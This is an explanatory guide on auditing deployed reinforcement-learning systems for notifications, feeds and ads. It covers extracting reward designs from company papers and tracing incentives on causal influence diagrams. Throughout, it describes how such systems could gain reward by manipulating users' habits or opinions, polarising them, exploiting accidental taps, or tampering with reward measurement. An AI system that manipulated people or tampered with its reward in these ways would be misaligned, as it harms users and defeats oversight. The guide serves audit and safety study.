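# Auditing deployed reinforcement learning systems in ads, notifications and feeds for unmodeled incentives

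## What these systems decide and what an auditor looks for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of earlier decisions how to choose actions that earn a large total reward over time. Several large internet companies use it to decide which notifications to send, how to order the videos or posts in a feed, and how to rank and price advertisements. Their engineers have described many of these systems in papers, engineering posts and released code. From these, an outsider can learn what number the company trained a system to increase, and then work out which changes in users, advertisers or the company's own measurements would raise it.

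Public sources cover only some of the deployed systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) found few confirmed deployments outside games, robotics and language models, and fewer still with adequate documentation. Almost all the confirmed deployments were at a handful of very large firms. The learned part usually makes one narrow decision within a larger system, such as choosing a shortlist of videos that another model then ranks.

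### One notification, step by step

An app might keep a queue of messages for each user, such as a notice of a colleague's work anniversary, and decide every four hours whether to send the top one. This example borrows its set-up from *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022), in which LinkedIn engineers Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues worked on a similar problem.

The *state* is the information about the user and context that the program receives when it decides. It might include the badge count (the number of unseen notifications on the app's icon), the number of messages sent in the past 24 hours and the time of the user's last visit. The *action* is to send the message or hold it. The *reward* is the number the program is trained to maximize. Here it is 1 if the user opens the app before the next decision and 0 otherwise, but in many systems it is a weighted sum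 of several platform metrics, minus penalties. Four hours later the program receives the *next state*, in which the badge count may have risen by one, or dropped to zero because the user opened the app. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps states to actions.

A message can bring a visit this afternoon but also add to the fatigue that keeps the user away tomorrow. Designers balance these effects by choosing a *discount factor*, written gamma or γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step into the future. At a gamma of 0.9, a visit in the coming step counts as 1, a visit one step later as 0.9 and the next as 0.81. Rewards matter for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, called the *effective horizon*. Here that is ten four-hour steps, or forty hours.

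The *Q-value* of an action is the estimated total discounted reward from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. The best possible Q-values satisfy a relation known as the Bellman equation:

Q(state, action) = expected value of [reward + γ × highest Q-value in the next state]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending a message gives a 30% chance of a visit in the next four hours, and holding it gives 20%. Sending also tires the user slightly, so the best total obtainable from the next state is 2.2 after sending and 2.4 after holding. With gamma at 0.9, the Q-value is 0.30 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 2.28 for sending and 0.20 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.36 for holding, so the policy holds the message. With gamma at 0, the Q-values are just 0.30 and 0.20, so the policy sends it.

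### How this differs from predicting clicks

Most older notification systems estimate the probability that the user will tap a message, perhaps combine that with other predictions, and send the message if the score passes a threshold. This score credits the message in full for a tap by somebody who was about to open the app anyway, and it leaves out whatever happens later. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues at Facebook, 2019) gives both problems as reasons for replacing such a score with the difference between two Q-values, one for sending the message and one for dropping it.

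LinkedIn's earlier system already dealt with the first problem. It predicted the probability of a visit with and without the message, and sent the message if the relative gain exceeded a threshold. But the threshold had to account for all later effects. At zero, the system would send whenever the short-term gain was positive, which Yuan and colleagues expected to annoy users and reduce visits in the long run. Engineers therefore tuned the threshold in live trials, which typically took one to three weeks. With reinforcement learning, they instead weigh short-term gain against later effects when they set the reward and the discount factor, so an auditor has to examine those.

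A *one-step bandit* sits between the two. It learns from rewards and experiments with its actions, but it treats each decision as finished once the immediate reward arrives. Facebook's platform included a check for whether a bandit is enough for a given problem. It is enough if no feature of the state both responds to the actions and predicts the reward. If the check finds such a feature, an auditor can use that as evidence that the system's actions change something, often something about the user, that the reward depends on.

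### How companies train, test and steer a policy

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from logged past decisions, without trying new actions during training. Companies favour it because otherwise a half-trained policy would experiment on real users. But a log holds little evidence about actions the older system rarely took. In a simulated notification system, Yuan and colleagues trained 128 policies on the same log with different settings, and only 38 earned more reward than the policy that had produced the log.

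A company normally tests a promising policy with an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new policy and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be chance is an effect of the policy. These tests often last only days or weeks. To detect slower effects such as fatigue, a company can use a *holdout*, a small random group that it keeps off a feature for much longer. The LinkedIn team trained and tested within one week and said the obstacle to going further was the burden of measuring engagement over about a year.

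A *PID controller* (proportional, integral, derivative) keeps a quantity near a target by adjusting a setting according to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Facebook used one to adjust the sending threshold so that the new policy sent about as often as the old one. Such a controller constrains the policy but is not part of the reward, so an auditor who reads only the reward formula will miss it.

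All of this happens inside an *outer loop*, the repeated retraining, A/B testing and retuning by which a company selects among policies and reward weights. The outer loop can favour effects that no single round of training was meant to produce. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small test problems in which a learner could improve its later scores by changing the data it would meet. Plain learning algorithms did not do this, but learners often did when an added outer loop periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in deployed systems, because the problems were simple and the loop was automated, while a company's loop is slower and involves people.

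### What counts as an incentive

A design gives a policy an *incentive* to change a variable if changing it is a way to earn more reward. This definition follows Krueger and colleagues, who say an incentive is present to the extent that a behaviour would increase performance, whether or not any learner has discovered it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that one can identify possible incentives from a causal diagram of a decision problem, without knowing the size of any effect. The method cannot rank incentives by strength.

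In the notification example, sending a message raises the badge count, and a higher count may prompt the user to open the app. LinkedIn's engineers built this effect into their simulator. If real users respond this way, a policy rewarded for visits has an incentive to raise the badge count, even by sending messages that are useless to the recipient. This claim is easy to confuse with several others that need different evidence.

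One claim is about what the designers intended, and the evidence for it is what they wrote, said or decided. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a feed whose designers want clicks from posts that suit each user's interests, but do not want the system to shift users' opinions to make their clicks easier to predict. Shifting opinions is also a way to get more clicks, so the system has an incentive to do it even though the designers do not want it to.

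Another kind of claim is about what the policy has learned to do. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons why a system may never act on an incentive: too little data, too little training, too small a model, or training that settles on a mediocre solution. A stronger opposing incentive may also outweigh it. A policy can also change something as a side effect, with no reward to gain from the change. An auditor needs logs from the trained policy, or experiments on it, to tell which of these has happened. Saying that the policy intends an effect is a further claim. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, whereas an incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable.

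On one definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues review, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires a comparison with what would have happened if the system had acted differently, which is hard to determine because people's habits and tastes change anyway, often for the better. Some incentives to change people are central to a product's purpose. A collision alarm, for example, prevents the crashes it predicts by changing what drivers do. The effects can also differ between users, since a notification badge that brings one person back to a useful job lead may cause another to waste an evening.

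### Stated, guarded against, unmentioned

An auditor then sorts the listed incentives using the documents. An incentive is *stated as an aim* if the documents name the outcome as something the company wants, as with visits in the example. It is *guarded against* if the designers recognised the outcome as a danger and responded to it, for example with a penalty in the reward or a *guardrail*, which is a limit or monitored metric outside the reward, such as a cap on messages per day. The remaining incentives, which follow from the design but fit neither category, are *unmentioned*, and only these are *unmodeled*.

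Message volume is a typical example of something designers guard against, because a reward made only of clicks and visits encourages a system to send many messages. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a LinkedIn design whose reward combines clicks and visits with a penalty on the number of notifications. LinkedIn's engineers call this penalty a guardrail, although it is part of the reward. The system still gains from sending any message whose benefit exceeds the penalty, such as one that adds 0.10 of a visit against a penalty of 0.05. A daily cap limits the number of messages but doesn't determine which ones the system sends.

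The badge-count incentive would belong to the unmentioned class if the design documents list the count only as an input. That label is provisional, because one more engineering post describing a limit on badges would move the incentive into the guarded class. The class also doesn't measure danger. A company may openly state that it aims to increase viewing time, and pursuing that aim may harm users more than any incentive its engineers overlooked.

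### Who audits, and in what order

Regulators have the strongest powers. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, and in 2026 it issued three preliminary findings relevant to these systems. The first, in February, concerned TikTok design features such as infinite scroll. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the finding exposed TikTok to a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover, and that TikTok rejected it as "categorically false". The second, in July, covered notifications and personalised recommendation algorithms on Instagram and Facebook, as MediaPost reported in *EU Commission* (2026). The third, in November, concerned a "rabbit hole effect" in TikTok's recommender, which the Commission described in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’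 feed in breach*.

The same law requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits every year, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for them. The platform hires the auditor, who must have no conflict of interest with it and can obtain internal information. The public may see less, because Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, allows versions of the audit report that omit confidential material.

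Academic researchers seldom get internal access to these systems. Studying a live recommender is difficult without its owner's permission, and Carroll and colleagues observe that owners rarely grant it when the results might damage their reputation. Journalists depend on interviews, leaks and tests with their own accounts. For both groups, design documents may be the best available evidence of what a system optimises. A regulator or an appointed auditor can use the same documents to decide which logs to demand.

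Whoever does the work, the steps run in this order, because each one needs the result of the one before:

1. Extract the decision problem from the documents: the state, the actions, the reward with its weights and penalties, the length of a step, the discount factor, and any guardrails or controllers outside the reward.
2. Find the variables that the actions can change and on which the reward depends, looking at users, at advertisers and at the platform's own measurements.
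3. Work out how far ahead the system is optimised, in days, sessions or notifications, and drop or downgrade any incentive that pays off too late to count.
4. Sort the remaining incentives into stated, guarded against and unmentioned.
5. Judge how likely it is that the policy, or the outer loop around it, has come to act on each incentive, and whether anyone is worse off as a result.
6. Mark which conclusions the documents prove, and name the log or experiment that would settle each of the others.

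## Extract the decision problem from the published documents

Few papers set out the whole decision problem in one place, so the auditor has to assemble it from scattered passages. The reward formula may be in the method section, its weights in a later experiment, and a hard limit on the policy in a paragraph about deployment problems. The auditor should mark each part of the problem as stated, inferred or missing, and note the passage it came from. The auditor can later ask the company for the missing parts.

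### The decision and its inputs

The decision a system makes is often narrower than the paper's title suggests. *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a Facebook system that chooses how many promotional notifications to schedule for a user, typically a day ahead. It picks one of six preset numbers, and other models pick the content. An auditor who suspects an incentive to send alarming messages would have to examine those models.

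The auditor also needs to know how often the system decides. Facebook's scheduler decides once a day. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese short-video app Douyin that decides both whether to send a notification now and when to consider the next one, up to 24 hours later. An entry that listed only "send or hold" would omit the choice of when to decide next.

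The inputs come next, because a policy can treat two users differently only if its inputs distinguish them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the inputs of a Pinterest system that adjusts how the company ranks ads. They include the user's age, gender and metropolitan area, purchases made on other sites, and the hour of the day. The engineers left out the current supply of advertisers' budgets and of user activity, which they found hard to measure or unavailable in time. Such omissions belong in the entry too. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter by a researcher in this area, lists pruning information as a separate risk because it can change what the reward function means for the policy. The entry for Facebook's scheduler can list only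 broad categories of inputs, because Liu and colleagues mention 50 features but don't name them individually, so outsiders can't tell whether signs of fatigue are among them.

### The reward, term by term

The auditor should record the name, sign, weight and scale of each term in the reward, and whether the term is *observed* (it counts something that happened) or *predicted* (it is the output of another model).

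Pinterest has reinforcement learning systems for ads, notifications and feeds. In the ad system, the reward is estimated revenue plus estimated value to the user. When an advertiser pays per click, estimated revenue is the predicted probability of a click multiplied by the advertiser's bid. Estimated value to the user is a weighted sum of three predicted probabilities: a click, a click that leads to more than 30 seconds on the advertiser's page, and a conversion such as a purchase. The policy therefore earns reward when the predicted probabilities are high, whether or not anyone clicks.

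In Pinterest's main feed, the rewards are observed. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that sets two of the weights used to rank posts, which Pinterest calls Pins. One reward is 1 if the user saves at least one Pin after a request to the feed, and the other is 1 if the user is shown at least one Pin as related to another. A second save after the same request adds no reward, so recording the first reward as "saves" would overstate what the policy can gain from a user who saves ten Pins after one request.

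To interpret a published weight, an auditor also needs to know how the quantity it multiplies is scaled. For click campaigns in the ad system, the weight on a click is 1.0 and the weight on a long click is 0.5. Before applying these weights, the engineers rescale each predicted probability so that the lowest in a training batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose the click probabilities in a batch ran from 1% to 5%. A probability of 3% would then enter the reward as 0.5, but an auditor who multiplied the published weight by the raw probability would get 0.03.

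### Steps, discount and the end of an episode

For Facebook's scheduler, a step is a day, and Liu and colleagues used live experiments to tune the discount factor between 0.25 and 0.9. The effective horizon is therefore between 1.3 and 10 days. They do not give the final discount factor, so the auditor should enter the range on the form.

An *episode* is the run of decisions over which a system adds up its reward, and nothing after it ends counts. Zhang and colleagues at Douyin give one day as their example. The user's first return to the app in an episode earns a reward of 1, and later activity earns nothing. Their formula includes a discount factor, but they don't give its value. Even with the value, an auditor would need data on the time between decisions to convert it into hours, because the system chooses that timing itself.

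### Data, overrides and the people who tune the system

The training data entry covers the source of the logs, the period they span and the share of traffic the company set aside for random actions. Facebook collected its training data from 0.5% of users. Pinterest's ad team used at most 0.5% of ad requests, and on those it chose at random among 1,000 combinations of weights. These random actions fill gaps in the older system's logs, so records of them may be the best evidence a regulator can ask for.

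An override is anything that can block or replace the policy's choice. Douyin has several. Fixed rules block new notifications for some minutes after the last one and after a user opens the app unprompted. An event such as a followed creator starting a live broadcast can trigger the system outside its regular schedule. A small filtering model discards about three quarters of requests before they reach the main model. At Facebook, a controller that holds total volume near a target can choose a smaller number than the one with the highest Q-value.

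Somebody also chooses the weights, using metrics that may not be in the reward. Facebook's engineers adjusted theirs by hand over two or three rounds of A/B tests and settled the trade-offs with product managers. Staff working on Pinterest's main feed can change the balance between saves and related Pins in a configuration setting, without retraining. At Kuaishou, another Chinese short-video company, software now does much of this work. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that propose changes to the recommender, write the code, run A/B tests and judge the results, while people review proposals and guardrail metrics can block a launch. Its headline results include a 0.561% gain in the time users spend in the app. If the agents select changes partly for that gain, time in the app influences the system even if it isn't in any reward formula.

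The last entry is whether the system was deployed, tested on live users, or only simulated, which papers can leave unclear. Zhang and colleagues state that their system is fully deployed. The abstract by Liu and colleagues refers to "a scale of billions of users", but their experiments covered about 50 million users for each type of notification, or 2–4% of monthly users. Yang and colleagues tested their policy on live ad traffic and were still building the logging and alerts to support its deployment. The safe entry for the Liu and Yang systems is "tested on live users" until another document confirms a launch.

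### Reward Reports and earlier documentation

A company could fill in most of these entries itself. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard document for this purpose, which designers would write before launch and keep revising. It has six sections:

1. System details: who runs the system, when the reward function was in use, and whom to contact.
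2. Optimization intent: the goal, the planning horizon, the metrics inside the reward, the metrics that staff watch or tune by outside it, and known failures.
3. Institutional interface: who is affected, what explanations they get, and how they can contest a decision.
4. Implementation: how the designers built the reward and scaled its terms, how they measure each one, what the states and actions are, and how often they retrain.
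5. Evaluation: the tests before and after launch, and any unexpected behaviour.
6. System maintenance: when the designers will revisit the report, which events would make them do so early, and a log of every change with the reason for it.

The best-known earlier format is the *Model Card*, a short document on how well a trained model performs, often broken down by groups such as age and gender. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) describes its standard example, a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. Such a card would be of little use for a notification system, because a click predictor can be equally accurate whether the company uses it to send one message a day or thirty. Designers who complete a Reward Report must also explain what they are maximizing and why, how they expect the system to change its surroundings, and what they altered after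 launch.

Government schemes have had the opposite weakness. Canada's algorithmic impact assessment includes yes-or-no questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" but requires little detail about the design that might cause harm. China requires companies to file short written answers about their algorithms' risks. Two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examined a partly public filing on the list of trending searches at Weibo, a Chinese social network. They concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the filing's contents.

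No large platform appears to have published a Reward Report for one of its production systems. The examples by Gilbert and colleagues cover Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a game-playing program, the film recommender MovieLens and a hypothetical traffic controller on a Californian freeway. They compiled the chatbot report themselves, from Meta's public documents and with help from its team. They left blank the entry on how the reward is measured, and they found no public schedule for retraining. The project's website, Reward Reports, offers a template and a repository but lists no report by a platform. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* introduces students to the format.

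*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier white paper by the inventors of Reward Reports, set out certification of reinforcement learning systems as the long-term goal, with trade and commerce regulators among the intended readers. Mehta and colleagues, who include the format's lead author, point out that a Reward Report does not track a system's performance continuously, and they suggest feeding users' complaints into it. For now, auditors have to work from papers that engineers wrote for other engineers.

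### Where extraction goes wrong

Some papers include metrics without naming them. The reward for Facebook's scheduler combines two daily metrics that Liu and colleagues never identify, and for business reasons they label the notifications only as types one to five. The correct entry in the form for each metric is "unnamed daily metric" rather than "visits", even though other notification systems reward visits. The auditor also has to flag every conclusion that depends on what these metrics count, because that is unknown.

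Published documents may also omit the weights in the reward. The Douyin system subtracts a penalty when a user turns notifications off. The engineers trained it to work with any penalty weight from 0 to 1 so that staff can change the weight without retraining, and Zhang and colleagues do not report the weight in use. If each event scores 1, losing a user's permission has no effect on the reward at a weight of 0, while at a weight of 1 the penalty equals the reward for a user's return. The auditor has to check whether a conclusion holds across that range.

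Sometimes the weights are published but hard to find. Yang and colleagues introduce three reward weights, α, β and γ, early on, but give their values only in a later section that compares alternative rewards. They also use γ for the discount factor. The discount factor is 0, so the policy optimizes only for the current request. But the reward weight γ is 0.5 for conversion campaigns, and anyone who mistook it for the discount factor would calculate an effective horizon of two steps.

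A formula can also conflict with the text around it. In the Facebook paper, the objective includes a discount factor and the text describes how the engineers tuned it, but the rule for updating Q-values appears without one. Taken literally, that rule has a discount factor of 1, so future rewards never lose value. The auditor should first check the typeset page, because conversion to plain text can drop a symbol, and a lost minus sign would turn a penalty into a bonus. If the conflict remains, the auditor should record both versions in the form. Here the text is more credible because it reports a specific range and how the engineers chose within it. In a less serious case, the Pinterest ad paper's formula for the number of possible actions, read literally, gives at least 59,049, but the stated total is 1,000, which fits ten values for each of three groups of weights.

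Papers also go out of date. The Facebook policy that Gauci and colleagues described is several years old, and we can't tell from their paper whether it is still in use. Douyin used to plan each user's notifications before the day began but has since replaced that system, so an audit based on a description of it would be out of date. Systems can change quickly, as when Kuaishou's agents produced ten launchable changes in three weeks. Each form should therefore describe one system as of one date.

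A system may not plan ahead even if its paper has "reinforcement learning" in the title. Yang and colleagues use the term in theirs, but they set the discount factor to 0 to get "a completely myopic agent" and leave long-term rewards to future work. Zhou and colleagues do the same for Pinterest's main feed and call their system a contextual bandit, a form of the one-step bandit. An auditor who relied on the titles might look for a policy trained to build habits over several weeks, when training gives these policies no credit for anything after the current request. Pinterest may still favour slower effects when it chooses among policies in A/B tests, so that outer loop needs its own check. The label can also be missing from systems that it would fit. Gilbert and colleagues argue that an ordinary predictive model raises many of the same concerns once a company acts on its outputs and retrains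 it on the results.

Finally, companies mostly publish what worked. Of 374 ideas at Kuaishou, ten (fewer than 3%) became launchable changes, although the company filtered out some ideas before any user saw them. Papers tend to mention failures only in passing, but these are worth collecting because they show what happens when a reward term is missing or wrong. Liu and colleagues tried rewards without the penalty on volume, got less from each notification, and had to end the experiment early. In Yang and colleagues' offline trials, five of six configurations failed to learn a useful policy.

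A published gain may also fail to carry over to another company. When Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier design on Douyin, users were active on 0.067% fewer days than under Douyin's older system, and slightly more of them turned notifications off. This is weak evidence against the earlier design, because Zhang and colleagues had developed a rival system and limited how often the earlier design could run, to match compute use. But it is a reason not to assume that a design works everywhere as reported.

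### The extraction form

Each form covers one policy. The evidence column holds the passage that supports the entry and one of three labels: stated, inferred or missing.

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System, company and date of each document | | |
| Status: deployed, tested on live users, or simulated | | |
| Decision: the options, and how often the system chooses | | |
| Related choices left to other models | | |
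| State: the inputs, and any known omissions | | |
| Reward terms: name, sign, weight and scale of each | | |
| Each reward term: observed or predicted | | |
| Step length | | |
| Discount factor | | |
| End of an episode | | |
| Training data: source and period | | |
| Share of traffic given random actions | | |
| Overrides: caps, filters, controllers and fixed rules | | |
| Who tunes the weights, and by which metrics | | |
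| Conflicts between passages or documents | | |

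## Find which outcomes the system gains by changing

The completed form lists what a system can do and what earns it reward. The auditor now has to find the changes in users, advertisers or measurements through which an action can raise the reward. These can be traced on a *causal influence diagram*, a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. The test for incentives by Everitt and colleagues works on such a diagram, so an outsider can apply it without the company's code or data.

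### Drawing the diagram

In a diagram, a *decision node* (a square) stands for the system's choice, a *utility node* (a diamond) stands for a reward, and a *chance node* (a circle) stands for anything else that can vary, such as the badge count. A solid arrow means that the node at its tail may affect the node at its head. A dotted arrow into a square means that the system has the information at the arrow's tail when it chooses. The arrows can't form a loop, so today's habit and tomorrow's habit would need separate circles.

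For a simplified notification system that makes one decision a day, an auditor would take these steps:

1. Draw a square for today's choice to send a message or hold it.
2. Draw a circle for the user's habit of checking the app. Add an arrow from the square to it, because messages may train people to check.
3. Draw a circle for tomorrow's visit, with an arrow from the habit. Add another arrow directly from the square, because the user may return tomorrow for an event that the message announced.
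4. Draw a diamond for the reward, with an arrow from the visit. Add an arrow from the square too if the reward includes a penalty for each message.
5. Draw a circle for the user's age, with a dotted arrow to the square and a solid arrow to the visit.

The auditor then traces every route along the arrows from the square to the diamond. One route runs from sending, through the habit and tomorrow's visit, to the reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that in a diagram with a single decision, an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable is possible if and only if such a route passes through that variable. "Instrumental" means that changing the variable is a means of earning reward.

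The habit and the visit both meet this criterion. The user's age helps predict visits but does not meet it, because no message can change the user's age. Suppose late messages also make the user sleep less, and sleep has no effect on visits. The lost sleep may be a harm, but the system gains nothing from it, so it is a side effect and not an incentive.

Real policies make many decisions. An auditor can treat the choice of policy as a single decision, or assume a fixed rule for later decisions and examine only the present one. Other decision-makers are harder to include. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes that earlier work on incentive criteria covered only one agent making one decision. This matters most in advertising, where advertisers adjust their bids in response to the platform. An auditor who draws the bids as a circle assumes that advertisers respond in a fixed way.

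### What a path proves

The formal definition of the incentive compares two expected rewards. In an invented example, the reward is 1 for a visit tomorrow, minus 0.03 for each message sent. The chance of a visit is 30% if the system holds the message and 36% if it sends the message. Of the six extra percentage points, two come from the announced event and four from a stronger habit. Sending has an expected reward of 0.36 − 0.03 = 0.33 and holding has an expected reward of 0.30, so the best policy is to send the message.

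Now imagine that the message goes out but the habit stays as it would have been without it. The expected reward falls to 0.32 − 0.03 = 0.29. Because 0.29 differs from 0.33, the system has an incentive to influence the habit. In general, an incentive on a variable X is present if, for every best policy,

expected reward with X as some other decision would have left it ≠ expected reward

If messages had no effect on habits, both figures would be equal and there would be no incentive, but the diagram could look the same, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses diagrams only to rule out such goals, not to establish them. For an auditor, a missing path is stronger evidence than one that is present, as long as the diagram leaves nothing out.

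Whether a system gains by changing a user can also depend on the size and timing of the rewards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives an example in which a system can push a user towards conspiracy theories. The first push yields a reward of −100 because the user dislikes it. Each later push yields 100 because the user's tastes have changed. The total is zero after two pushes and 100 after three, so pushing is the best policy for a system that plans more than two steps ahead.

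The discount factor therefore determines which rewards belong in the diagram. *MONA* (2025) applies the same criterion to a training method that optimises one step at a time. An ordinary reinforcement learning system has a possible control incentive over every later state and reward, but a system trained this way has one only over the current step. Pinterest's main feed has a discount factor of 0, so the auditor should leave out tomorrow's rewards.

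You also can't tell from a path what a system intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that intention and control incentives have the same graphical criteria, so the same diagram is compatible with both.

### Opinions that the state leaves out

Engineers often describe a recommender's state as a record of recent behaviour, such as clicks by topic over the past day. If an auditor copies only that record into the diagram, it will show paths from a recommendation, through the next record of clicks, to the reward. These paths look harmless because the designers want people to click on what they see.

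*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) argues that such a diagram omits a cause. In its example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The students' next clicks therefore depend on something outside the state.

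The expanded diagram has a node for the user's hidden interests and opinions, with an arrow to the clicks that the system records next. It also has an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read may change them. This adds a path from the recommendation, through hidden opinions and later clicks, to the reward. The system may therefore have an incentive to change opinions, even if its documents never mention them.

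Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering* and define it at two levels:

- It is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the hidden interests, meaning that it can affect them and would expect more reward by doing so.
- A policy *exploits* it if, in at least one state, the policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

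The case for adding the node is sound because the path criterion requires that the system can affect a variable, not that it observes the variable. Leaving opinions out of the state limits what the policy can respond to, but its recommendations can still change people's opinions.

They support some arrows better than others. The story of Alice and Bob supports the arrow from interests to clicks, but the arrow from recommendations to interests rests on intuition. Carroll and colleagues offer better support for that second arrow, citing studies in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences. But the arrow doesn't belong in every diagram. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) models each listener as having a fixed hidden type, which stands for lasting preferences. Past recommendations affect later behaviour through the listener's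 history. In that model, the system could gain by changing a listener's history but not their underlying taste. An auditor should record the evidence for each arrow separately.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also conclude that user tampering is learnable in nearly all leading recommenders that use reinforcement learning. The diagram can't establish that, because under their own definition changing opinions must also raise the expected reward, and whether it does depends on the size of the effects. In their simulation, a system did learn to polarise users, but they chose the simulated effects.

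Their definition of exploiting is broad as well. Suppose a recommender stops showing a topic every day because the repetition would make the user tire of it. Without that effect, it would have kept showing the topic every day, so the policy counts as exploiting user tampering even though it protects the user's interest in the topic. An auditor therefore has to report the direction of the change as well as its existence.

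### Why fixes for reward tampering do not carry over

*Reward tampering* means that a system interferes with the process that calculates its reward, for example by altering the program that scores it. A system that influences a user to click more changes the user, while the formula still gives 1 for each click. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore class such user tampering as tampering with the environment's response to an action, though it can resemble reward tampering because the user's response determines the reward.

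The distinction matters because Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had worked out several remedies for reward tampering:

- The system judges future outcomes by its present reward function, while planning for the fact that its later decisions may follow a changed one.
- The system judges future outcomes by its present reward function and ignores any later change to it.
- The system treats feedback from users as evidence about a fixed goal that it cannot alter.
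- The system uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a safe policy.

Every remedy except the one that ignores later changes assumes that the hidden quantities behind the reward don't affect what happens next in the environment. A user's interests violate this assumption because they influence the next clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that designers can't remove the link by leaving past clicks out of the state, since a recommender without that data couldn't learn which recommendations succeed.

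For a recommender, the remaining remedy would be to train a model of the user's preferences in advance and reward the recommender for the clicks the model predicts, whatever the user actually does. The recommender would then gain no reward by changing the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues proposed this design for recommending posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the model goes out of date, so a user who independently develops an interest in politics would still see few political posts.

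The original proof for this remedy also assumes that the reward function is *private*, meaning it cannot directly affect the environment. Recommenders break this assumption because a user's interests affect the environment through clicks. So the remedy works for recommenders only if the frozen model fully replaces the user in calculating the reward, and no effect of earlier recommendations leaks into the model. To prevent leaks, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone.

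Pinterest's ad system also earns reward from predicted clicks, but predicted rewards give this protection only if the model that makes the predictions is frozen. If a company retrains its click predictor on behaviour that the recommender has already influenced, that influence changes the reward calculation. User tampering and reward tampering then overlap, so the sharp distinction that Kasirzadeh and Evans draw between them no longer holds.

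The platform's measurements need their own nodes for a related reason. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. A notification system could similarly gain by sending messages when people often tap them by accident, which would raise logged visits but not wanted visits. The auditor can see this path if the diagram has separate nodes for wanted and logged visits.

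### Facebook's automated check

With access to logs, an auditor can also look for paths statistically. Facebook's Horizon platform includes what Gauci and colleagues call a data understanding tool, which engineers use before training a policy to catch badly formulated problems. It works as follows:

1. It trains a neural network on the logs intended for the policy. From the current state and action, the network predicts a range of possible next states and rewards, with a probability for each.
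2. It masks each feature in turn by setting it to its average value. The more this worsens the predictions, the more important the feature is.
3. It varies the actions in the data and measures how much each feature of the predicted next state changes.
4. It looks for a feature of the state that both responds to the actions and helps to predict the reward.

The tool rejects a problem if no feature of the state scores high on both measures, so a pass suggests that the system's actions affect the reward by changing some feature of the state. Gauci and colleagues don't report which features scored high on both measures in Facebook's notification system, but a regulator could ask Facebook for them.

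A pass suggests a causal path but doesn't prove one. If the older system mostly sent messages to active users, the logs could make sending appear to cause activity. A feature can also predict the reward without affecting it. Data from the small share of traffic that received random actions would help with the first problem, because the older system's policy didn't determine who got a message. A rejection doesn't rule out an unmodeled incentive, since the tool tests only recorded features and would miss a change in opinions that those features don't reflect.

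Researchers have since built a similar search into the training of recommenders. The method in *On Causally Disentangled State Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (2024) identifies the parts of the state that recommendations change directly, such as browsing history, and the parts that influence those. It treats both as essential for learning the policy. If a company used such a method, the selected features would be a good first set of circles for an auditor's diagram.

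### Ranking what the diagram finds

Nearly everything about a user can end up on a path from the system's actions to its reward. Carroll and colleagues observe that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that its reward will often depend on what they do. There is also no single correct way to divide a person into habits, moods and beliefs, so an auditor can always add another circle to the diagram.

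The auditor therefore has to rank the findings. To roughly measure each incentive, the auditor multiplies the weight of the reward term by how much the system can change the quantity that the term counts, then checks whether a guardrail limits that way of changing it. The table applies this, with invented numbers, to an imaginary video feed that earns a reward of 1 if the user returns the next day and 0.1 for each video opened.

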